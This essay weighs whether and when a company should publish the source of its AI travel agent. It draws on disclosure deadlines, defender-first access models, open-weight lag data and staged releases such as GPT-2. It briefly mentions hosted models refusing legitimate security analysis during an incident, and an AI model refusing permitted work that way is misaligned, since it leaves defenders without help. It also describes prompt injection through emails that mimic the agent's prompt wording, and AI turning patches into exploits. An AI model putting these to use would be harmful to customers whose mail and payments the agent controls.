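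The NHS case is good evidence that outside readers find flaws. The Software Stewardship Lab had a better tool than most public bodies could get, used it on open-source software, and told NHS England what it found. A hostile group with the same tool could have found the same flaws and kept quiet, and this presumably frightened NHS England. Still, NHS England learned about the flaws because someone outside was looking. Open projects may also get money that private ones can't, from the $35 million fund Anthropic launched in August to help secure open-source software.

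Cal.com saw the same benefit while it maintained its public and private repositories side by side. Williams writes that the company fixed each vulnerability in the repository where it was first found, then copied the fix to the other. As the two codebases diverge, fewer fixes will work in both.

Secrecy may also put off honest researchers more than thieves. A reader of the technology site LWN, nim-nim (2026), observed in *Closed source also has similar problems* that announcing a flaw is legally much safer in free software than in a proprietary program whose owner has expensive lawyers. Thieves avoid this risk because they don't announce the flaws they find. The travel company could reduce the problem without publishing its source by promising not to sue people who report flaws in good faith.

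How much the travel company would save depends on which code it publishes. It built the agent partly from standard components, and it already benefits when other users check them. Few people would have a reason to pay for checking the code that connects the agent to the company's airlines and bank, because hardly anyone else will run it.

### Copies and finished programs

NHS England could make its repositories private, but it couldn't recall the copies that others had already made. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's digital unit at the time, raised this objection in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* on the blog shkspr.mobi. Eden thought that AI developers had already collected the code for training, and Eden had also helped to back up every NHS repository. The licences allow anyone to republish those backups. List (2026), in *The Code The British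 Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)*, describes a volunteer called Jonty who keeps a public list of code that British government bodies have removed, with copies. List found that the collection was mostly "flotsam and jetsam". An attacker who wants the old NHS code can therefore get it with very little effort.

Copies of the source go out of date. If a company rewrites a fifth of its code every year, an old copy matches about half of the running system after three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). This rate is invented for illustration. Cal.com had already rewritten the code that handles log-ins and data, so its closure probably hides more than the NHS one. The unchanged code still matters because flaws can go unnoticed for a very long time, as the one in the operating system did.

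A company that keeps its source private may still give customers something close to it. Customers who install a program receive a file of instructions for their computer, and specialists have always been able to slowly work out part of the original design from such a file. AI now does much of this work. Anthropic says Mythos Preview is "extremely capable" at turning finished programs back into plausible source code, according to the security vendor Penligent. In *Claude Mythos #2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement in the model card that the model found previously unknown flaws in both closed-source and open-source software. Plausible source is not the original and lacks the developers' comments and change history. The LWN reader warned in May that the job takes more than connecting a model to a standard tool. But each better model makes it easier, so keeping the source of an installed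 program private protects it less every year.

Eden's favourite example, England's Covid contact-tracing app, offers limited evidence on this question. NHSX published the app's source as soon as the public could download it, and Eden says that the open code caused no security incidents, although hostile states had every reason to study it. The case is useful because the app was live, sensitive and on millions of phones. But anyone with a phone could have taken the finished app apart, so publishing its source helped attackers less than publishing server code would have. Attackers in 2020 also had no model like Mythos.

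Code that runs only on a company's servers is better hidden. Eden argues that AI tools can easily probe websites, but probing reveals only how a service responds, and the owner can log suspicious requests, slow them down or block the sender. The owner can't detect someone reading published source at home. Private server code can still leak through a careless employee or a break-in, so Kerckhoffs's test applies to it too.

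| Where the code has been | What outsiders can already get | What privacy still hides |
|---|---|---|
| In a public repository until recently | Probably a complete copy | Changes made since it closed |
| On customers' computers, never published | The finished program, and plausible source rebuilt from it | Comments, history and some of the design |
| Only on the company's servers | The service's responses | Nearly all of the code, until it leaks |

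The travel agent's harness belongs in the last row. Grok Build ran on its users' own computers, so before xAI published it, it was in the middle row, and secrecy protected it less than it protects the travel agent. A single product can have parts in several rows. If the travel company offers a phone app that talks to its hosted agent, the company would gain little by withholding the app's source while it repairs the server code.

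### What the owner does with the time

Even well-hidden code gets safer only if someone repairs it. If a system starts with N flaws, and its developers add a new ones and remove r each month, it has N + (a − r)t flaws after t months. If it starts with 40, and the developers add two a month and remove six, 16 are left after six months. If they remove only one a month, there are 46, and publishing the source is more dangerous than it was at the start. Real flaws differ in seriousness and nobody knows the true N, but waiting helps only if r is greater than a.

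Keeping the source private can itself make a system less secure. GDS warns that a private repository may give a team a false sense of security and make repairs feel less urgent. It also calls closing the source a possible "one-way door", because teams' code drifts apart once they stop sharing it and becomes harder to reopen. GDS gives no figures for these warnings, just as Fogel gives none for his about shortcuts, but a busy team would probably behave this way.

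Neither Cal.com nor NHS England has offered evidence that, with its source closed, it is repairing flaws faster than new ones appear. Williams lists vulnerabilities that Cal.com fixed before the split, so its engineers were working on the problem, but the company has not said what it must finish before it could reopen its source. NHS England may be repairing its systems in private, but it has not given outsiders a way to tell. According to Kimmich and John, by September it had published neither a threat model nor the funded plan that Abed had asked for in May.

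The travel company is better placed than either to benefit from a two-month delay for an audit, because no stranger has a copy of its harness. If the harness had been on GitHub for the past year, making it private for two months would hide little more than the repairs, and the company would do better to leave the code open and start fixing it at once.

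## Whom does a delay hold back?

If the travel company keeps its harness private for two more months, thieves can't read the code, but neither can customers or the researchers who might have reported a flaw. The wait is worthwhile only if holding back the thieves matters more than holding back everybody else. Security researchers have long faced a smaller version of this choice when they find a single flaw in somebody else's program.

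### The 90-day deadline

A researcher who finds a security flaw could publish it at once, which warns users but also shows attackers what to do. Keeping quiet isn't safe either, because the vendor may never fix the flaw and somebody else may find it. Most researchers compromise through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately, allow a fixed time for a repair, and then publish. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) puts the customary period at 90 days, with a possible extension of 30. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum post that proposes a similar rule for AI models, cites Google, which allowed 90 days after breaking SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function.

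A deadline is useful because the vendor pays for the repair while users suffer most of the harm from an attack. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a planner who sets the deadline and a vendor who then decides when to release the repair. They found that the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the planner should shorten the deadline to speed up the repair. The planner should still allow some time, because immediate disclosure would expose users before a repair can exist, but not unlimited time, which would let the vendor keep putting the repair off. They also found that a longer period doesn't always produce a better repair. If some users can protect themselves in the meantime, for example by switching off the faulty feature, the planner can set an even shorter deadline.

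These results concern deadlines that one party sets for another to fix a single known flaw in ordinary software. The travel company would choose its own date and publish code with an unknown number of flaws. The point about incentives still applies, since a company without a date can postpone its repairs indefinitely. But 90 days is the time allowed for fixing one problem that somebody has already described, so that figure doesn't apply here.

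Even for single flaws, the 90 days may no longer protect users as well as they did. Landolt and colleagues note that the arrangement works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor can repair it before attackers find it, and attackers need longer to turn the repair into an attack than users need to install it. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with open weights, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. While the travel company runs the only copy of its harness, it can avoid this by installing each repair before publishing it. Once other businesses run copies, attackers can learn from every published repair what is wrong with the copies that nobody has updated.

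The case for disclosure can also be stronger when flaws are easy to find. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann (2019) modeled disclosure as a game between vendors, users and a hacker, and found that it can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily find unknown flaws. Such a hacker will probably attack anyway, and disclosure at least gives users a reason to install the repair. When flaws are hard to find, disclosure may reveal one the hacker would never have found. Since AI can search public code far more easily than a private program behind a website, Canann's result gives the travel company more reason to stay silent for a short time than it gives a project whose code is already public.

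### A head start for defenders

Landolt and colleagues apply the idea of a protected period to AI models that find flaws. In their game, a lab that has trained a new model decides how many weeks defenders should have it before attackers do. The lab can also release it to both at once or withhold it from both. Release here means giving access to a model, so the game covers hosted models as well as open weights, but not the source of an agent.

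Once the lab has chosen, a defender and an attacker race to repair or exploit the same flaws in widely used software. Each side attempts one step a week, and its model determines the chance of success. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a working attack, and can then strike every week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker can also find the flaw by working backwards from a shipped repair.

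The attacker gains what the defender loses, and the game ends after 48 weeks. Landolt and colleagues can therefore solve it by working out each side's best move in the final week, then in the week before, and so on back to the start. They do this for every possible head start and subtract a penalty for each week of delay. The lab picks the head start that scores highest.

Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success, so the paper uses estimates from GPT-5.1, which played a panel of five security specialists, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each specialist read the same benchmark results and estimated the chances for five AI models. The panel's averages for the last two models were as follows.

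| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an attack | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Work back from a repair to an attack | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a repair | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a repair | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with a weekly chance κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready after about 7.1 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). The defender needs about 10.2 weeks, including one to ship the repair, and users must then install it. An attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs about 11.7 weeks, so the defender is about a week and a half faster on average, though either side could win a particular race. These sums ignore the attacker's second route, but they show why giving the defender the better model first helps. Giving it to both sides doesn't help, because moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview saves the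 attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only three.

In the full game with two flaws, the attack frequency is 0.34 if both sides get Mythos Preview at once. The lab does best with a head start of 24 weekly rounds, or 168 days, which lowers the frequency to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates at random within the panel's range of disagreement, some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which pair of models they compared.

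The length of the window is much less certain than the case for having one. The best window is 12 weeks if there is one flaw instead of two. The length also depends on the weekly cost of delay, which the paper chose from the range where the lab faces a real trade-off. A higher cost shortens the window. The panel's agreement is also weak evidence, since its five members are the same model in different roles.

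The bigger problem is that the game assumes a delay holds back the attacker. Until the lab releases the new model, the attacker has to use the old one and can't steal the new one or switch to a rival's. The game also has only one defender, who gets access on the first day, so no defender is left out. Mozilla was in roughly the defender's position under Project Glasswing. According to Landolt and colleagues, it reportedly used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. A volunteer who maintained a small program and wasn't invited had to use the older model, like the attacker in the game.

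### Attackers with other options

Commey drops the assumption that attackers have to wait. In this model, the effect of a delay on each group depends on how soon it could get an adequate substitute, another route to the same capability such as a rival's release, a stolen copy or access bought through an intermediary. States and organised criminals have the means to look for one, but small organisations and volunteer maintainers, who make up most of the defenders, often don't. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get, so they gain most from a public release.

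Commey's model compares four policies for an AI system's weights. The lab can keep control by hosting the system, give selected defenders a head start and then publish, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with almost none. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, though these still deter some casual misuse.

Suppose a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ a year. Its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Releasing the weights at the start would have given both groups the capability for certain, a slightly larger gain for defenders.

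A release can benefit adversaries more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, a release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders by the end of the first year. If opportunists would never have found a substitute, a release gives them the whole capability, however quickly everyone else could have got it.

Commey derives a threshold for the adversaries' rate, above which release beats control. Let G be the total harm that adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start, counting later harm for less at a discount rate of ρ a year. Control doesn't prevent all of this harm, because adversaries who find substitutes at rate λ still do a share λ/(λ + ρ) of it. Now let D be the amount by which release would be worse than control if adversaries had no other route at all. Release is better once the harm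 that control fails to prevent exceeds D:

G × λ/(λ + ρ) > D

Writing θ for D/G, this gives the threshold

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and θ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better than control only if adversaries need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. With θ = 0.9, the average would have to be under four months.

There may be no threshold. If θ is 1 or more, release is worse even when adversaries already have a substitute, because opportunistic misuse or the harm from an irreversible mistake is too great. If θ is zero or less, the benefits of release justify it even when adversaries have no other route. Control could therefore still be right even if a hostile state will get the capability anyway, because it could keep the capability from others who otherwise would not have it.

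### Will defenders finish in time?

A defender-first window achieves its purpose only if the chosen defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the window lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of success as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the race had no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

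In the baseline, defenders finish at a rate of 2.5 a year, or in just under five months on average, and λ is 0.95. A three-month window has about a 0.42 chance of success, and a one-year window has a 0.70 chance. The chance can't exceed 0.72 however long the window is, so almost all the benefit comes in the first year. With a three-month window, doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance to 0.65, slightly more than the 0.60 from doubling the window to six months.

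Slow defenders get very little from a window. If they need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4), a one-year window works about 11% of the time. A permanent window would add almost nothing, since the limit is one in nine, or about 11.1%. Knowing that a company will give defenders a year of exclusive access is therefore very little help in judging how much protection they will get.

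The formula also covers only one representative deployment. It leaves out the possibility that a selected defender leaks the model, and it doesn't account for how many at-risk systems belong to someone on the list.

### How far the results depend on the inputs

Commey combined all these effects in a larger model and calculated which policy would do the most good overall. At the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does slightly more good than immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as advice, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

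Since the baseline values are only illustrative, Commey repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Of the 642 combinations in which a window was best, 118 were close to a tie. The percentages count combinations of assumptions, many of which may be unrealistic, so they are not probabilities. They also depend on the range allowed for each input. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges, but in 32.3% when they were widened, almost level with immediate release with safeguards at 33.4%.

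In this model, whether controlled access wins depends more on the number of casual attackers than on the speed of adversaries. Controlled access wins 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 25.3% in the quarter with the slowest adversaries to 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. Public argument about release, however, tends to concentrate on hostile states.

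### How soon do substitutes arrive?

The best available evidence on substitutes is how far open-weight models lag behind comparable closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a four-month lag on short cybersecurity tasks, as the previous section mentioned. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the same open model, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model nearly seven months older on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks to test on, and none had active defenders.

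Later measurements are similar. In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. For general ability, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months since January 2026. The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

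These figures are all below the 1.05 years for adversaries in Commey's baseline. Suppose a substitute will arrive on a known date, L years away, and attackers cannot get one sooner. The chance that defenders finish first is then 1 − e^(−μL). With Commey's μ of 2.5, that is 57% for a lag of four months and 77% for seven. Extending the window after the substitute arrives does no further good.

Commey points out that a lag between release dates is still only a rough guide to how long a particular attacker has to wait. A state that steals the weights doesn't have to wait for the open model, and a small gang may not know how to use it once it is released. Price is unlikely to stop many attackers. AISI estimated the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

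An open-weight release also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey's model can't represent this, because it treats each group's wait as independent. If most substitutes are open-weight releases, withholding a model gives adversaries little advantage over defenders, but it also holds back opportunists for only a few months. The advantage that worries Commey would have to come from theft, resold access, or greater skill with models everyone can download.

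Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to get a substitute by any route
- how long it takes different defenders, and what it costs them, to get one that they can legally use
- how quickly defenders turn access into working protection
- how many people would attack only because a public release made it easy, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection comes from having many defenders, and whether attack or defence makes cheaper use of the same capability
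- how often hosted models block legitimate security work, and how long it takes to get an exception

There is a little evidence on some of them. During the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, hosted models refused to analyse real attack code, and the company switched to an open one. This shows that such refusals happen, but not how often. In the same month, the White House announced a clearing house for flaws found by AI. Commey notes that the announcement gave no repair times, which would show whether defenders are using their head start.

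### Should open models stay behind?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for restriction to keep terrorists from getting AI that could help them build a bioweapon or attack infrastructure. They say every state has an interest in this, and that open weights increase the danger. In Commey's terms, terrorists are attackers with few substitutes, so a delay holds them back more than it does a state. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to guard their weights better, which would lower λ. But a lab that guards its weights perfectly gains only a few months if a competitor then publishes a similar model.

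*Thoughts on open source AI* accepts that open models will eventually reach dangerous levels. It says that before publishing a model, the developer should find out what new kinds of harm it makes possible, tell the people affected, and wait until society can cope with those harms. If the model could write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, good detection tools would have to be widely available first. The post imagines a world in which open models stay two years behind the best closed ones, which are by then used to watch for attacks. The gap was about that long when the post was written and Llama 2 was a leading open model. Lags measured since then have been four to ten months, which leaves much less time to prepare.

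The post models its proposal on responsible disclosure but removes the deadline. If society needs ten years to prepare for a capability, the developer has to wait that long. The wait is easy to justify when the harm would be catastrophic, but Arora and colleagues' vendor hurried only because a deadline was coming. Without one, the people who should be improving their defences can take as long as they like, and the model never comes out. The post acknowledges this problem and suggests fining them. Its author endorses the whole proposal only about 50%. One commenter objected that no evaluator could rule out every new harm, so the proposal would amount to a ban for all but the largest developers.

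Another commenter worried that a model might be harmless when published and become dangerous later, as people found better ways to use it. An agent's harness is one such way, because the same model can do much better in a different harness. Publishing a harness can therefore improve models whose weights are already public. A travel company's harness is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but the developer of an agent built to break into networks would have to take the possibility seriously.

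*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Brooks points to defences outside the model, such as banks blocking payments and laboratories screening orders for dangerous materials. If open models always stay behind, everyone who needs the best AI has to rent it from a few companies and can't inspect it. Brooks would still accept outside testing before release. Brooks is right that restrictions have drawbacks. But the commentary's claim that the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage dates from August 2025, and after Mythos Preview it is no longer a safe assumption in cybersecurity. Requiring confident evidence also works badly for an irreversible step like release,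 because that evidence may come from the harm itself.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term because useful technology would spread faster. In the long term, he thought sharing source code and scientific results could narrow the gap between competing developers, so that a developer who paused for safety would lose the race. He was more favorable to openness about safety methods and goals. A delay in publishing therefore holds back rival developers too, which may give the leader time to be careful or may simply increase its power.

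A delay doesn't hold back the developer, which can still use the withheld model to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the AI Futures notes blog, argues that this is the main danger, because the public then sees only older systems and fewer outsiders can notice that something is going wrong. The post recommends against delaying public deployment unless the lab also slows its development and internal use. It concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release helps competitors do AI research, which it calls plausibly the biggest drawback of release. The post uses "deployment" to mean letting people use the model, so most of its argument doesn't apply to the travel company, whose agent is already in public use. It would apply to an agent that a company uses only for its own research.

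### Waiting to learn something

Waiting can help even if it holds nobody back, because the developer may learn something before taking an irreversible step. Suppose the travel company would gain €100,000 by publishing a sound harness but lose €400,000 by publishing one with a serious hole, and the chance of a hole is 15%. Publishing today is worth €25,000 on average (0.85 × 100,000 − 0.15 × 400,000). A two-month audit would cost €20,000, including the benefits lost to the delay. If the audit catches a serious hole four times out of five and the company repairs what it finds, waiting is worth €65,000 on average (0.97 × 100,000 − 0.03 × 400,000 − 20,000).

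So waiting can be right even when publishing today would be better than never publishing. Waiting would be worth much less if the company could recall its code, because it could then publish at once and withdraw the code at the first sign of trouble. With these invented figures, the delay would not be worthwhile if the audit found fewer than about 27% of serious holes. The company also tends to learn less from each further month of waiting than from the one before.

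Neither formal model includes the benefit of finding out during a delay whether release is safe. In both, the lab commits to a policy at the start and can't change it. Commey's one-off cost for irreversible release makes publishing at once less attractive, but it doesn't account for what the lab could learn by waiting. Both models may therefore undervalue a delay in which somebody is running tests.

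### The formula for an agent's code

Commey's formula can be applied to a harness if its terms are redefined. For one flaw in the travel agent's permission rules, μ is the rate at which the company finds and repairs the flaw, λ is the rate at which attackers learn of it without the published source, and τ is the time until publication. The result is the chance that the company repairs the flaw before attackers learn of it.

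What counts as an adequate substitute also differs between a harness and a model. Anyone who wants a travel agent can build one from standard parts, so secrecy does almost nothing to keep that capability from criminals. Someone who wants to rob this company's customers needs a specific flaw in this company's rules, and no rival's release will contain it. They would have to probe the service, bribe an employee or steal the code. That may take far longer than the few months in which open-weight models catch up, so the measured lags are weak evidence about λ here. The lags still matter indirectly, since a better model makes probing faster.

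The rates in this table are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the situation.

| Situation | μ per year | λ per year | Two-month wait | Six-month wait | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, never published, audit under way | 6 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Hosted, never published, nobody looking | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Public until recently, audit under way | 6 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

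If the harness has 40 such flaws and the company audits it during a six-month wait, the company repairs about 35 in time. Attackers find about three first, and one or two remain at publication. The formula treats each flaw separately, but a thief who steals the whole harness can look for all 40 at once. It also leaves out flaws that developers add during the wait.

The travel company can estimate μ much better than an AI lab can. A lab that gives defenders early access to a model depends on thousands of organisations to install their own repairs. The travel company repairs its own servers, and its records show how long each fix took after the problem was reported. It knows less about how many flaws remain unreported, and it can only guess at λ, though attempted break-ins and outside reports would give it some idea.

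Customers have no way to check how the agent handles their mail until the company publishes the source, regardless of what thieves discover in the meantime. With an audit under way, making customers wait a year instead of six months would raise the chance of repairing a given flaw in time from 0.89 to 0.92.

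## What can be disclosed before the source, and how have staged releases gone?

The travel company's customers can check some things before the whole source is released. While the company finishes its audit, it could publish the system prompt, let an outsider read the code, or release the permission rules on their own. This is staged disclosure, which means publishing information about a system, or parts of it, in a planned order before the whole source or instead of it.

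Solaiman sorts what a developer can release into access to the model, material that helps outsiders analyse its risks (such as documentation and test results), and material that helps them replicate it. These categories overlap, but a developer can usually publish a good deal about risks before publishing anything that makes the model easy to copy. The travel agent's customers already have access to the running system, and the company has to decide how much it can show them without helping people who want to rob them.

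### Seven stages for the travel agent

| Stage | What outsiders can now check | What they still take on trust | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of behaviour and limits | Whether the agent they use behaves as described | Rare behaviour, and anything that happens out of sight | Little that a customer couldn't find out |
| Architecture, interfaces and prompts | Whether the stated design and instructions are acceptable | That these are the real ones, and that the code enforces the limits | Which tools are worth hijacking, and how the company words its instructions |
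| Evaluation results | Whether the hosted agent does about as well, if the company also publishes the test cases | That the company chose fair tests and reported them all | Which kinds of attack still work |
| Inspection by named outsiders | Who looked, for how long and at what | The inspectors' skill and independence | Nothing, unless an inspector leaks |
| Single components | How that part behaves when they run it | That the rest of the harness uses it | Flaws in that part |
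| Full code | How the harness handles mail and money | That the company runs this version, and how the rented model behaves | Flaws anywhere in the harness |
| Weights, if the company owns any | How the model behaves without the company's filters | How the company trained it | A model to retrain and use unmonitored |

Customers can test parts of a description straight away. If the company writes that the agent never pays more than €600 without confirmation, a customer can ask for a €700 flight and see whether the agent asks for confirmation. They can't test a promise to delete their mail after 30 days, because the deletion would happen on the company's servers.

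The prompt is more useful to a thief than it may look, because the agent reads strangers' emails, and a thief who knows how the company phrases its instructions can write an email that imitates them. But the company can rewrite a prompt in an hour, while changing the architecture may take months. So it makes sense to publish early what the company can change quickly, since whatever a thief learns from it soon goes out of date.

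A perfect test score doesn't rule out a failure rate that would matter to a company with thousands of customers. Suppose the company reports that its agent resisted all 300 malicious emails in a test. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass that test about once in 20 tries (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

With a named inspector, customers have to trust the inspector instead of the company. This is an improvement only if the inspector is free to investigate thoroughly and report what they find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. The same problem would arise with an agent, and might be worse, because a serious tester has to try to make the agent misuse a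 payment.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested that developers of future AI with general abilities could publish the code that defines a system's goal but not the code that achieves it. Outsiders could then judge the goal without receiving a working system. The travel company could do something similar by publishing the code that ranks hotels and keeping the payment code private. Customers could confirm that the ranking ignores commissions, but they would also need to know that the agent follows the ranking, since a language model given the list could still recommend the fourth hotel. Krakovna also warned that it is hard to verify how much of its technical information an organisation is sharing.

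The company could change the order in the table and bring in an inspector before it publishes anything, which would let it fix flaws while attackers still know very little.

### Proving later what ran

When the company publishes its source in 2028, customers may want to know whether this code handled their mail in 2026, since the company could have deleted an embarrassing part before release. The company can make such a deletion detectable by publishing a hash of the source in 2026.

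A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. On the day it deploys a version in 2026, the company computes the hash of the source and publishes it with the date, somewhere it can't edit afterwards. When the company releases the source in 2028, anyone can compute the hash of the files. If it matches the published hash, the company had exactly these files in 2026.

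The company should do this for every version it deploys, and hash each file separately. Then it can release the permission rules early, and people can still check the files it releases even if it has to withhold others. A hash alone may not hide a short secret. If a file contains only the payment amount that triggers the fraud check, a thief can hash every whole amount up to €10,000 in well under a second and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and revealing the string when it releases the file.

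A matching hash still doesn't show that the company ran those files. Computers often run a program that other software has built from the source, and two builds of the same source tend to differ in trivial ways, such as the time of the build. Developers can remove these differences to make the build reproducible, so that anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical program. This works well for a phone app because customers have the program on their phones. They can keep its hash, build the released source in 2028 and compare the hashes.

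Publishing a hash works less well for a hosted agent, because customers never hold the program and can't check that the company's servers ran the version that was hashed. An auditor could compare hashes on the servers on days the company doesn't choose, or the company could use processors that sign a record of the program they load. Neither method covers the rented model. The company can record the name and version of the model it called, but only the model's owner can publish a hash of the weights.

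If the company fixes flaws during the wait, the version it releases won't match the hash from 2026, so it has to publish the old version as well. Publishing the old code is fairly safe once the company's own servers run the repaired version. Passwords written into the old code would be a bigger problem, because removing them changes the hash.

A hash of a long file gives an attacker practically no useful information, and publishing one takes minutes. The company can start publishing hashes on the first day, before it has decided whether to publish anything else.

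### GPT-2

The best-documented staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media, so it first released only the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. The largest, with 1.5 billion, came out in November, 264 days after the announcement.

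*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did between releases. It worked with four outside groups, giving them either the larger models under a legal agreement or a secure way to generate text with them. Researchers at Cornell studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's output after the model was retrained on specialised text. OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums that had a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements.

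The monitoring found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. Those people mostly showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but no sign that anyone was building tools for either. The Cornell work suggested that as models got larger, further increases in size did less to make their text harder for people to detect.

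These findings are reassuring about amateurs. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Also, if the 355-million-parameter version wrote text too poor for a profitable spam campaign, nobody would have misused it, and OpenAI would have learned little about a version four times the size.

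Critics complained at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and that other researchers couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have. OpenAI's own monitoring lends some support to the first complaint, because OpenAI attributed the forum discussions of misuse to the media attention that followed the launch.

Other critics built the model themselves. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rely on obscurity, because it had already described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could reproduce the rest.

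OpenAI could have changed each stage in response to what it learned after the previous one. It wrote that finding misuse in the wild would affect the timing of its releases, so a serious case in June might have delayed the August model. By November someone else had already released a version, so holding back the largest model would have achieved much less.

In May OpenAI published sample text from all four model sizes, including the two it was still withholding. This may have been the most useful step, even though it released no new capability, because people could start training detection software on the withheld models' output before anyone outside OpenAI could run them. The travel company could similarly publish records of invented bookings, including every tool call, so that other businesses can learn to recognize a hijacked agent.

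The rest of the GPT-2 method doesn't work well for an agent's code. Researchers can learn roughly how a larger model will behave by studying a smaller one of the same design. But studying an AI travel agent that can only search for flights would reveal little about holes in the payment code, because search and payment are different pieces of software.

### Stable Diffusion

In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, offering a hosted version first and publishing the weights later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. The company could still use what it learned after the leak to improve its own service, but it could no longer keep the model from anyone. Solaiman adds that serious research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so 12 days would not have been enough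 for much of it.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who hold a copy. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 3% with three inspectors and about 40% with 50 early testers (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This suggests showing an agent's code to a few people on the company's own machines before sending copies to a larger group. A leak can also happen without any recipients, as it did with Claude Code.

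### Kimi K3 and the same-day releases

In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it opened hosted access to the model. In its launch post on the Kimi website, the company set a deadline of 27 July for the weights and explained that it was working out technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers so that the model would run reliably elsewhere. This was a reasonable use of the time, but it had nothing to do with deciding whether to release the weights.

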